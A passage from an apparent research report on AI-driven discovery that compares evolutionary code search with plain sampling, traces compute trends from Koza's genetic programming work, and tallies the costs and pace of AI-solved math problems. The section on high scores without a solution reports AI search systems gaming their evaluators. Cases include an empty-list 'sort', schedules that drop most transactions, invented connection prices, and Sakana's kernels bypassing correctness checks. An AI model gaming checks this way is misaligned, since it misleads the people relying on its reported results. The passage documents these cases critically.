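| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 times | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 4.8 times | 0% | 0% |

The paper's description of evolution's advantage as "often an accounting artifact" overstates what the token count shows. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal candidates lowered the average advantage only from 9 to 7 percent. On four of the five tasks, evolution had little advantage under either measure.

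The small margins may also understate what evolution can do. The comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens used in the evolutionary runs. By then independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still making progress.

### What selection adds

Evolutionary systems do more than select programs. AlphaEvolve, for example, also uses an archive and islands. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such additions help by comparing a range of more elaborate search set-ups with a baseline that always edits the best program found so far. The tests used four language models on three mathematical problems, with more than 3.1 million model outputs in total.

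No set-up was reliably better than the baseline across these 12 combinations. The most promising one edited a random earlier program a fifth of the time, but after correcting for the 30 set-ups tested, its lead could easily have been luck. Full versions of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, did worst.

This is evidence against the extra machinery, but the baseline itself uses selection. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested selection more directly by comparing a method almost the same as the baseline with repeated edits of the original program. Building on the best program was clearly better for packing circles, but not significantly different for a problem about sums and differences of sets.

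Some of the late progress in an evolutionary run may not need a language model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that on mathematical tasks, ordinary tuning of the numerical settings in one intermediate program often matched or beat the run's final result. Tuning cannot as easily replace the early changes to a program's structure.

Selection mattered far more when the candidates were random than it does when a language model writes them. Koza's filter search started from a single working capacitor, so almost everything in the final filter came from later generations. Kannappan and colleagues list random search among the methods that genetic programming beat by orders of magnitude on finite algebras. A language model's first attempt, by contrast, is often already a sensible program.

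The best argument for evolutionary systems is that they can test fewer candidates, which matters when each test takes a lot of computing. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates that it can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each one. Beck and colleagues needed 7,168 model outputs to find their best circle packing, while ShinkaEvolve needed about 150 to find its own. The two groups used different language models, and ShinkaEvolve had its expert hints, so the methods don't account for the whole difference. But if each test took 100 hours, 150 candidates would need 15,000 hours and 7,168 would need over 700,000, so a few thousand extra tokens per prompt would hardly matter by comparison.

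Evolution can also help when testing a candidate takes little compute. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. With 64 candidates per run, all the evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after its first few attempts. The methods were given equal numbers of candidates, not tokens, so prompting alone probably had a smaller token budget.

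### High scores without a solution

These comparisons assume that a higher score means a better solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects cases where it didn't. In one, researchers gave GenProg, the program-repair system by Forrest, Weimer and their colleagues, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which is always in order.

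The database-scheduling task in the table above had almost the same flaw. A program must arrange transactions so that they all finish as early as possible, and the evaluator calculates

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total finishing time)

The evaluator checked that the transactions in the schedule were valid, but not that every transaction was included. Oved and colleagues found that the best program from one method scheduled all of them, finished in 227 and scored 4,386. A program from another method scheduled only one in every 100, finished in 46 and scored 21,277.

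Only two of that method's 40 runs found the trick, but anyone reporting only the best run would report one of those two. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs in their token study and counted only complete schedules, the method's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. This correction was much larger than any from counting tokens.

Running a program again doesn't always expose a false score. In the data-transfer task, the evaluator took the price of each connection from the submitted plan, so a program could lower its bill by writing in lower prices. The false score was the same on every run, and the group discovered it only by comparing the plan with the real network.

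Sakana AI made a public mistake of this kind in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common versions. Outside users soon tested the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large gain. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check. The company apologized, tightened the evaluator and began revising its paper.

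A search can also reach a misleading score by luck. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with several calls to a language model. A procedure's accuracy varies from one test to the next, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring procedure tends to keep a lucky one. The chosen procedures lost more than ten percentage points on a new set of questions. They did worse than the human-designed method of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, which lost only about five points.

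### Five checks on a packing record

A reader can examine a reported discovery by asking about its evaluator, human input, rivals, repetitions and size. The table does this for the circle-packing record that Beck and colleagues announced. The problem is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

| Check | The packing record |
| --- | --- |
| Does the result pass a strict test of the whole task? | Yes. The group added checks after seeing programs cheat, and allowed no overlap in the record packing. |
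| What did people supply? | The problem and the evaluator. Runs without the usual hints and starting program reached the same best score as runs with them. |
| Does a simpler method do as well for the same effort? | No. Repeated sampling with the same number of model outputs did worse. |
| How many runs were there? | Three per method in the main comparison. The record is the best score, from a set-up with a longer time limit. |
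| How much better is it than the previous best? | The sum of radii rose from 2.6359830774 to 2.6359830849. |

The search does well on the first three checks, and selection deserves some of the credit because repeated sampling fell short. But the improvement is less than eight billionths. The record is probably the same arrangement of circles as before, with the positions and sizes calculated a little more precisely.

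## How does the number of discoveries grow with computing power?

More computing power allows longer searches or more of them, but its effect on the number of discoveries is hard to measure because researchers rarely repeat the same search on larger and larger computers. The longest record comes from Koza, whose group used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002. Each new system was between 7 and 22 times as fast as the one before, and together the five produced 28 human-competitive results.

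### Five computers and 28 results

Koza gives each system's capacity in petacycles per day. A petacycle is a million billion cycles, or ticks of a processor's clock. He doesn't report how many cycles each system ran, but its daily capacity multiplied by its time in service gives an upper limit. The Parsytec machine could run 0.44 petacycles a day, so over the six calendar years from 1995 to 2000 it can't have run more than 0.44 · 365 · 6, or about 964 petacycles. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

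| System | Years of use | Relative speed | Results | Most it could have run, in petacycles | Results per 1,000 petacycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 64 Transtech transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | 29 | 68 |
| 64-node Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 964 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha machine | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | 3,504 | 0.6 |
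| 1,000-node Pentium II machine | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 32,850 | 0.4 |

Between the transputers and the Pentium machine, the available computing power rose about 1,100-fold, while the number of results rose sixfold. Results per cycle therefore fell by a factor of nearly 190. Among the four machines that produced results, this rate fell from each machine to the next.

The real fall was probably different, because the machines must have stood idle for an unknown share of the time. But idle time can't explain all of it. Late in the period, the group evolved its six counterparts to recently patented circuits in runs of 80 hours on the Pentium machine, or about 100 petacycles each. The transputers could have done less than a third of that in their whole working life, and they produced two results. Even if none of the Pentium machine's runs failed, each of those circuits took at least 6.8 times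 as much computing as a transputer result.

The overlapping periods distort the table more. The group still had the Parsytec for the first part of the Alpha machine's service, and it had the much faster Pentium machine for most of the rest. The Alpha's two results, from more than three times the Parsytec's capacity, therefore don't show that the machine was a failure. A small group can also prepare only so many problems a year, however fast its computer. Koza adds that a cycle does different amounts of work on different machines.

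He relates the growth in results to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power as chips improve. His own figures, however, point mostly to the use of more processors. The Pentium machine had 1,000 processors and the LISP machine had one, which leaves a factor of only 14 for faster clocks. This comparison omits the extra work that newer chips do per cycle. The distinction matters for budgeting because chips improve without any effort by the buyer, but a thousand processors cost more than one.

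### A ladder of harder problems

While the yield fell, the results became more impressive. Koza describes a ladder with five rungs:

1. On the LISP machine, the group solved toy problems from artificial intelligence.
2. The transputers produced two human-competitive results, neither related to a patent.
3. The Parsytec machine rediscovered inventions patented in the 20th century, such as Campbell's filter.
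4. The Pentium machine matched inventions patented after 2000.
5. A much longer run on the same Pentium machine produced the two patentable controllers.

The Alpha machine has no rung of its own. Its main advance was that the search could also design a circuit's physical layout.

The last step came from a longer run rather than a faster computer. The group's runs on the Pentium machine took 3.4 days on average, and the one that produced both controllers took 28.8 days. Koza counts this as a 9.3-fold increase, although his two figures give 8.5. The 28.8-day run used about 864 petacycles, almost as much as the Parsytec machine could have done in six years.

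Part of the progression in Koza's results reflects when the work was done. No computer could have matched a post-2000 patent in 1996, because the patent didn't exist yet, and later inventions aren't necessarily harder to reproduce. Koza's group also chose harder problems and improved its methods as its machines got faster. His tables don't include a rerun of an old problem on a newer machine, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from speed.

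The best evidence for Koza's reading is the length of the successful runs. An 80-hour run on the Pentium machine would have taken about 127 years on the LISP machine, and the 28.8-day run about 1,100 years. The early computers could not have produced the later results, at least not with the methods the group had by then. Koza expected the trend to continue as computers got faster, but his data support only the more limited claim that more computing allowed the group to solve harder problems, while the amount of computing needed per result rose rapidly.

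### Two laws of repeated attempts

Mathematics predicts some of this rise in the computing needed per discovery. The simplest way to use more computing is to repeat an attempt, and two formulas describe the results. One applies when an attempt either succeeds or fails, as with a proof, and the other when each attempt gets a score, as with a filter design.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

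1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For scores, suppose that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of n scores then lies above the average by roughly

√(2 ln n)

standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table works through both cases. In the last column, scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, at 1% per attempt | Average best score |
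| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 82.4 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 88.5 |

In the second column, a few hundred attempts are almost certain to solve the problem. This holds for one problem with a known chance of success, but a list of open problems contains easy ones, hard ones and some that the system will never solve.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the share of unsolved problems falls with repeated attempts when some problems are harder than others. In the simplest case, the problems' chances of being solved on a single attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unsolved after n attempts at each problem is then 1/(n + 1), which is 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after 100. If every problem had a 50 percent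 chance instead, only 0.1 percent would remain after ten attempts. The share falls more slowly on the mixed list because the easy problems are solved early and most later attempts go into the hard ones.

This is a power law, in which the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is proportional to n⁻ᵇ for some fixed b. Here b is close to 1, so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. A list with more very hard problems has a smaller b. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number unsolved.

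Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 competition mathematics problems that a family of small language models had attempted many times. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the first formula predicts, while the average across problems followed a power law. They also proved that a power law appears only if the set of problems has the right proportion with tiny chances of success. The slope therefore depends on the problem set as well as the system, so a slope measured on one set may not hold for another.

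The same pattern appears on open problems. *h1* averages the published success rates of the simple version of AlphaProof Nexus on six formally stated Erdős problems. If all six had been equally hard, three attempts at each would have solved 73 percent of them on average, and ten attempts 99 percent.

| Attempts per statement | Expected if all six were equally hard | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
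| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 6 | 93% | 76% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% |

Most of the shortfall comes from Problem 125, which the simple version solved only 10 percent of the time even with ten attempts. Repeated attempts would presumably have achieved much less on the 344 statements that the full system failed to settle.

Failures can also set an upper limit on the likely chance of success. GPT-6 Astra tried 56 of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures repeatedly and never solved them, failing 172 times in all. If its average chance of success had been 5 percent per attempt, the probability of failing every time would have been about 1 in 7,000. The average was probably below 2 percent, and for some of the conjectures the chance may be zero.

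The formula for scores is less encouraging because growth slows from the start. In the table, increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 100 adds almost ten points, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only six. The square-root formula overestimates scores when there are few attempts (at 100 attempts it gives 3.0 standard deviations, while the true average is 2.5), but it gets the slowing growth right. Doubling from 4,000 to 8,000 attempts should add about a sixth of a standard deviation.

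In their token study, Oved and colleagues had a language model write up to 8,000 independent programs for each of five tasks. The last doubling of the number of programs improved the best score by 3.6 percent for planning data transfers, 1.4 percent for the triangle problem, less than half a percent for the two scheduling tasks and nothing for circle packing. Circle packing scores are limited by the best possible packing, so they stop rising even sooner than the bell curve predicts.

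Evolutionary search can do better than this because the average score rises from round to round along with the best. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that when a search for control programs went from 45 language model calls to 200, the success rate of the evolved programs rose from 40 to 70 percent and their average length fell from 80 lines to 59. But that is one comparison between two budgets, and the gains must slow eventually because the success rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

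### Counting the failed attempts

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that people now discuss solutions to Erdős problems in terms of their "per-problem cost", much as they once discussed Erdős's cash prizes. The published figures usually cover only successful attempts, so they overstate how many problems a given amount of spending solves.

In *OEIS Open* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI ran several general-purpose language models on the 492 conjectures about number sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The paper gives an average cost of $10 per success, but this excludes the 345 failed attempts, most of which ran until they hit the limit. At $50 each, those attempts would add $17,250, raising the cost per success to about $127.

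The table applies the same correction to other runs. Where the cost of failed attempts is unpublished, the last column assumes that each cost as much as a successful one.

| Run | Tried | Solved | Tried per success | Reported for successes | Estimate with failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 11 | 3 hours | 32 hours |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 39 | a few hundred dollars | about $12,000 |
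| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 11 | about $10 | about $110 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, number sequences | 492 | 147 | 3 | $10 | $127 |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 34 | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |

The estimates in the first three rows are probably too low, because a search stops when it finds a proof but otherwise continues until it reaches its limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues, for example, let a failing search run for 3,000 sessions. The $12,000 figure also assumes that "a few hundred dollars" means $300. The three hours that Mowshowitz reports for OpenAI is an average per solution found, and the 372 include partial results. The table leaves out OpenAI's ten results from August because the number of problems tried is unknown. It also leaves out Aletheia's run because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, 13 answers to 700 problems is not a success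 rate for proofs.

Leaving failures out of the average cost can mislead even when they are rare. *h1* gives an invented example of a search that finds a proof for $1 in 80 percent of cases, finds one for $100 in 10 percent, and spends $100 without finding one in the remaining 10 percent. Its successes cost $12 on average, but the cost per success rises to about $23 when the failures are included.

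When failed attempts are included, AlphaProof Nexus and FrontierMath both come to roughly $10,000 per solved Erdős problem, although the FrontierMath list is much harder and was attempted by a newer system. The number-sequence conjectures cost about a hundredth as much, probably because most of them had received little attention before.

### What the next dollar buys

The price also rises quickly within a single run, which an average doesn't show. Adamczewski recorded how much each model had spent on a conjecture when it found a proof. The share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau up to $200.

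Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 conjectures with a limit of $50 each. At that rate, raising the limit to $200 should add about six more. The 64 still unsolved would each cost another $150, or $9,600 in total. Each extra success would therefore cost at least $1,600 on average, more than ten times the average for the first 30.

*h1* contains a similar comparison on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems written in Lean. The system solved 670 in one pass for about $6,200. Solving the last two took eight further attempts at each and cost between $5,800 and $7,900, depending on whether the remaining attempts at a problem stop once one succeeds. One of the two had a faulty statement in the first pass, so it may not have been especially hard. Only one of the eight further attempts at the other problem succeeded.

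On FrontierMath Erdős, a pricing mistake provided an accidental experiment. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't yet know GPT-6 Astra's prices, so they metered it at those of an earlier model, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually ran to about $560. The official score counts only what Astra solved within $300, but the extra spending can be compared with what it produced:

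- With the $300 limit, two results cost about $20,000.
- The overrun cost about $17,000 more and produced a third result, the disproof of Erdős problem #1.
- All further attempts cost at least another $180,000 and produced two more.

The cost of one more result therefore rose from $10,000 to $17,000 to about $90,000. Only about $2,700 of that $90,000 was spent on solving the same conjectures again. These figures rest on five results in total, so a little luck could change them a lot, and the later attempts also varied the set-up. But the trend is in the same direction as in the other two cases.

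The success rate also depends on how the money is divided between attempts. On five of the Erdős statements, *h1* compared one long attempt with three separate ones, using the same model and counting failures. The long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5 percent at an average cost of $138, while three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. During a long attempt, the model can drop a bad approach and still use its earlier results, which a new attempt lacks. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

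### More computing or better models?

Budgets usually grow as models improve, so it is easy to confuse their effects. On the number sequences, the best score rose from 30 percent with a $50 limit (Claude Opus 4.8 on all 492 conjectures) to 44 percent with a $200 limit (the newer Claude Fable 5 on a random 100 of them). At the $200 limit, the two newest models led the previous generation by only a few points, so most of the rise must have come from the larger budget or from luck in the choice of the 100.

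AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9 percent of the same conjectures at about the same reported cost per success. Opus 4.8 was a few months newer than the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, and it worked in a much simpler loop of writing and testing. Adamczewski credits the simple loop, but the model also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

*h1* comes closer to separating the two. It tests every system on the same 100 formal statements of research problems. People have already solved these problems, so solving one isn't a discovery. An earlier agent from Google DeepMind solved 66 of them with a limit of $100 per problem.

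| System | Limit per problem needed to solve 66 |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind's agent | $100 |
| *h1* with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 |
| *h1* with GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 |

Google DeepMind hasn't named the model in its agent, but the *h1* team infers that it was also Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, a better loop around the same model cut the budget needed to a quarter, and a newer model in the same loop cut the remainder by nearly two-thirds. Raising the spending limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $25 to $150 added only seven solutions. The newer model may have had an unfair advantage, because the solutions were already public and could have been in its training data. The team says it can't measure this.

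*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an older study, suggests a simple way to express such gains. It plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, for models of different sizes from the same family. The curves had similar shapes and were mainly shifted sideways. So going from one success rate to a higher one took roughly the same multiple of attempts for each model, and a better model reduced the number of attempts needed for a given success rate by a roughly constant factor.

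Nobody can yet calculate how much a better model reduces the budget needed for the hardest problems. Four models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, and those scores don't show whether they would have needed ten times the budget or a million times the budget to match Astra.

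## How fast are discoveries arriving?

Budgets and models have grown together, so a count of results by date reflects their combined effect. Mathematics has the best counts, because people keep lists of its open problems and a proof needs no physical test. Judging whether the recent pace is unusual requires knowing how quickly people were solving these problems before AI systems were used.

### Two base rates

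Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems provides one base rate. Between January 2024 and August 2025, when language models were still little help with such problems, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine. That is an average of 5.6 a month, or 67 a year.

This figure overstates the rate of discovery, because people had solved some of the 111 problems years before the website recorded the solutions. The list also grew from a couple of hundred problems in 2023 to nearly 1,000 by August 2025, and the site gained readers who might remember an old paper. Early AI totals also overstate discovery, since most of the AI help that Scientific American counted was literature search.

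The other base rate covers more famous problems. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people posed and resolved them, and in 2020 it updated the list. Many of the conjectures were still open, so nobody could say how long they would last. Leaving them out would have made conjectures look easier than they are. The group used a standard method from medical statistics, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which gives the share of conjectures still open at age t as

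S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product runs over every age up to t at which someone resolved a conjecture. For each such age, nᵢ is the number of conjectures known to be open just before it, and dᵢ is the number resolved at that age. Suppose there are ten conjectures and mathematicians resolve one after 20 years, which leaves 90 percent open. Two others are only 30 years old today, so they drop out of the sample at that age without counting as resolved. If someone resolves one of the remaining seven after 40 years, the share still open is 0.9 · 6/7, or 77 percent.

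The real data closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On such a curve, every open conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any given year, regardless of its age.

Bergal warns that several biases distort this figure. People are probably more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes the half-life look too short. But a conjecture may also become famous because it is hard, which has the opposite effect. Few data points support the far end of the curve. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors.

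The two base rates differ widely. Even if all of the nearly 1,000 problems on Bloom's site had been open, a half-life of 117 years would predict about six solutions a year, and the site recorded 67. Old solutions account for some of the gap. Most of the rest probably reflects how little attention many Erdős problems had received, whereas many people have usually tried and failed to solve a conjecture listed on Wikipedia. AI solutions to obscure problems should therefore be compared with the faster rate, and AI solutions to famous problems with the slower one.

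### A count that doubles every six weeks

VibeMathed is a public catalog of AI contributions to open problems. Its editors choose the best-known results by hand, import full solutions to Erdős problems from a list that Terence Tao keeps, and review submissions from readers. Each entry must cite a primary source that others can check. The catalog grades credit as "AI-discovered" if the model produced the central argument or object, "AI co-developed" if it supplied essential steps of a proof led by people, and "AI-assisted" if its help was material but smaller. It excludes papers in which AI only did the writing, drew figures or ran routine checks.

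The catalog's first entry dates from July 2025. The doubling time between two totals is

T = days · ln 2 / ln(later total / earlier total)

| Date | Total contributions | New per day since the previous date | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 31, 2025 | 14 | | |
| March 31, 2026 | 66 | 0.6 | 40 days |
| June 30, 2026 | 258 | 2.1 | 46 days |
| August 9, 2026 | 510 | 6.3 | 41 days |

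Over the whole period the total doubled every 43 days on average.

The website opened only in July 2026, so its editors had to add earlier results afterwards. The series starts a year before the website opened, so it must use the dates of the results, not the dates when editors entered them. Adding an old result therefore raises the early totals and makes growth look slower, rather than creating a false burst of discoveries. The compilers also say the catalog is complete from November 2025 onwards.

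Results still missing from before November 2025 would have the opposite effect, but a small one. If 16 were missing, every total in the table would be 16 too low, and the three doubling times would become 62, 52 and 43 days. The most recent figure would hardly change.

It is harder to correct for the number of people trying. Until May 2026, most new AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. If twice as many people try the same model on twice as many problems, the number of solutions rises even though the model is no better. The doubling time therefore depends on how many people are trying as well as on how good the models are.

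At the same rate of growth, the total would reach about 1,300 on October 6 and 3,200 on November 30, the dates of two large additions. The first is OpenAI's October release of 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of them, or about 234, are fully solved. The second comes from Left to Solve, a website that gives open problems to anyone with an AI coding agent and checks the answers in Lean. It opened on November 26 and reported 2,616 solutions by November 30 (Tom's Guide, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*).

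Adding these to VibeMathed's August total gives 3,360, very close to the extrapolated curve. It would be a mistake to take this as confirmation.

The total in *Left to Solve* includes proofs awaiting review, already known results and proofs of misstated problems. Many of its problems are conjectures about number sequences that few people had ever looked at.

The catalog also scores each problem from 0 to 100 by how much mathematicians cared about it before it was solved. The scores are rough because a language model assigns them by comparing each problem with fixed examples. A typical Erdős problem scores 10. The table tracks the highest score among problems settled with AI, using the catalog's reference values for the last two.

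| Date in 2026 | Problem | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 20 | Unit distance conjecture | 40 |
| July 10 | Cycle double cover conjecture, about covering every link of a network exactly twice with loops | 55 |
| July 20 | Jacobian conjecture, about when one polynomial map can undo another | 65 |
| September 8 | Navier-Stokes problem | 85–90 |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | 100 |

A record of this kind can only rise, and it rises faster when more people try. But the rise from 40 to 100 in six months is hard to attribute to enthusiasm, because mathematicians had been trying to solve these problems for decades. The series can't continue because the Riemann hypothesis defines the top of the scale.

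### The 100 most discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks problems by how often papers mention them. This provides a fixed list for measuring the share that AI has solved, which a catalog of successes lacks. Of the 100 most mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

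These figures imply at most 31 resolutions in 34 years, or 0.46 per half-year, so the pace rose at least 70-fold. The half-life from AI Impacts gives an even larger ratio. The number of resolutions it predicts among 100 open problems in half a year is

100 · (1 − 2^(−0.5/117)) ≈ 0.3

The actual number was more than 100 times as high. One sample consists of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and the other of the problems that researchers write about most, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. Over the 34 years to 2025, the same half-life predicts about 18 resolutions per 100 problems, which is within a factor of two of djbinder's upper limit of 31.

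An AI company can't improve its score in a ranking by mentions by picking easy problems, but such a ranking favors large fields and problems that other theorems assume, such as the Riemann hypothesis. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models judge which of two problems is more important. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. The large share of well-known problems therefore doesn't depend on one way of ranking them.

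The evidence doesn't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine can often search for and check by calculation. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21 percent (78 of 372). Some of the counterexamples, such as the one to the unit distance conjecture, also needed a long proof.

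### Old problems run out, and results come in batches

The 68 problems left on djbinder's list are probably harder than the 32 already solved, since the easier ones tend to be solved first. If they were equally easy, half of them would be solved in 11 months. Even at that steady rate, 32 percent of the remaining problems every six months, the list would yield 32 results, then 22, then 15. The pace on a fixed list has to fall eventually, however good the solvers are.

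If VibeMathed's total kept doubling every 43 days, a longer list of open problems would only delay the date when the total passed it. Left to Solve lists 57,410, of which 1,939 already have a statement in Lean. VibeMathed's total would exceed 57,410 in late May 2027.

It is unclear whether mathematicians can replace open problems as fast as AI solves them. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". He also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians came up with new conjectures by struggling with old ones, so solving the old ones quickly could cut off the supply.

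Minor conjectures seem unlikely to run out soon. Preprints posted in just over six weeks of early 2026 contained at least 890, a rate of over 7,000 a year. Few of these will matter as much as the problems on djbinder's list, so the number of solutions could keep rising while their average importance falls.

Human effort is shrinking too. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". People like Alon would have solved some of the problems that AI now solves, and the old base rate no longer describes what would happen without AI.

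Publication dates also distort the curve. OpenAI said in September that its models had resolved more than 100 problems, but it released the papers on October 6, along with many more, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. At the pace of July and early August, 372 results would have taken the whole field about two months. A monthly chart based on publication dates would show a quiet September and a spike in October, although the model may have done much of the work earlier. A six-month window like djbinder's reduces some of this distortion, but one large release near either end could still change the total considerably.

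### The verification backlog

The measured pace also depends on what counts as an accepted result. VibeMathed gives every entry one of six levels:

| Level | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Lean-verified | Lean accepts the whole proof, and an independent source confirms that the formal statement matches the problem |
| Independently expert-verified | Named experts with no stake in the result have checked and endorsed it |
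| Site-confirmed | The main website for such problems accepts the solution, or VibeMathed has rerun the calculation itself |
| Lean-checked, statement unaudited | Lean accepts the proof, but nobody independent has compared the statement with the original problem |
| Unreviewed | Nobody independent has checked the mathematics |
| Contested | Someone disputes the result, or its authors have withdrawn it |

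The catalog doesn't rank the top two levels against each other, because Lean and human experts catch different mistakes. It records journal publication separately because journals are far too slow to serve as the measure.

By August, the number of results without independent verification was growing quickly, and OpenAI's release then increased it further. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release's Lean proofs matched the original problems. Under VibeMathed's rules, most of the results with a Lean proof would have been on the fourth level and most of the others on the fifth.

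ProofAtlas provides another sign of the delay. Its October 6 edition marks only six of its 500 problems as having a "resolution claim under review", while Leech and colleagues counted 90 in that day's release.

A backlog of unreviewed results can grow quickly when arrivals increase exponentially. Suppose that reviewers can check six results a day, about as many as arrived in early August, and that the daily number of arrivals doubles every 43 days. After 43 days, about 110 results would be waiting. After 129 days, 48 would arrive each day and about 1,800 would be waiting. If reviewers doubled their capacity once, they would soon fall behind again.

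Formal proofs reduce the work of checking a result. The paper on the October result about the zeros of the zeta function has 199 pages, while the formal statement has nine lines. Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the whole paper. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read".

A formal proof can be confirmed well before mathematicians finish reviewing a version in ordinary mathematical language, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on November 20. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that it ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean and that two organizations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed it the next day. By November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the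 University of Waterloo has explained the main argument in 15 steps. There are also two full versions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no independent mathematician has completely reviewed either.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait while mathematicians examine the solution, according to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. A chart based on Lean checks would place the proof in November 2026, but one based on the institute's rules could not include it before the end of 2028.

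## How do the results compare with what forecasters expected?

Koza ended his 2010 list of 76 results with a prediction. As computers got faster, he wrote, genetic programming should produce "an increasing flow" of human-competitive results, and more impressive ones. His argument was about time. The six circuits that matched patents issued after 2000 had come from runs of 80 hours. If available computing power kept doubling every 18 months, the same run would take about 48 minutes after ten years and under half a minute after 20. (Koza's own figure for 20 years is 48 seconds, but a hundredth of 48 minutes is 29 seconds.)

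Koza did not quantify the "increasing flow", but his group's record allows an estimate. Between the transputers and the Pentium machine, the speed of the group's computers rose about 1,500-fold and the number of results rose sixfold. If that relationship had held, a further hundredfold gain in computing power would have roughly tripled the number of results.

It is hard to tell whether the field sped up in the 2010s. Koza's list ends in 2009, and the analysis of Humies winners ends in 2013 and covers a prize with a limited number of awards. Evolutionary search is still in use, since it won a medal for chip layout in 2024 and five of the six finalists in 2026 list its older techniques. But the Humies only reward evolutionary methods, so these results don't show that the field sped up.

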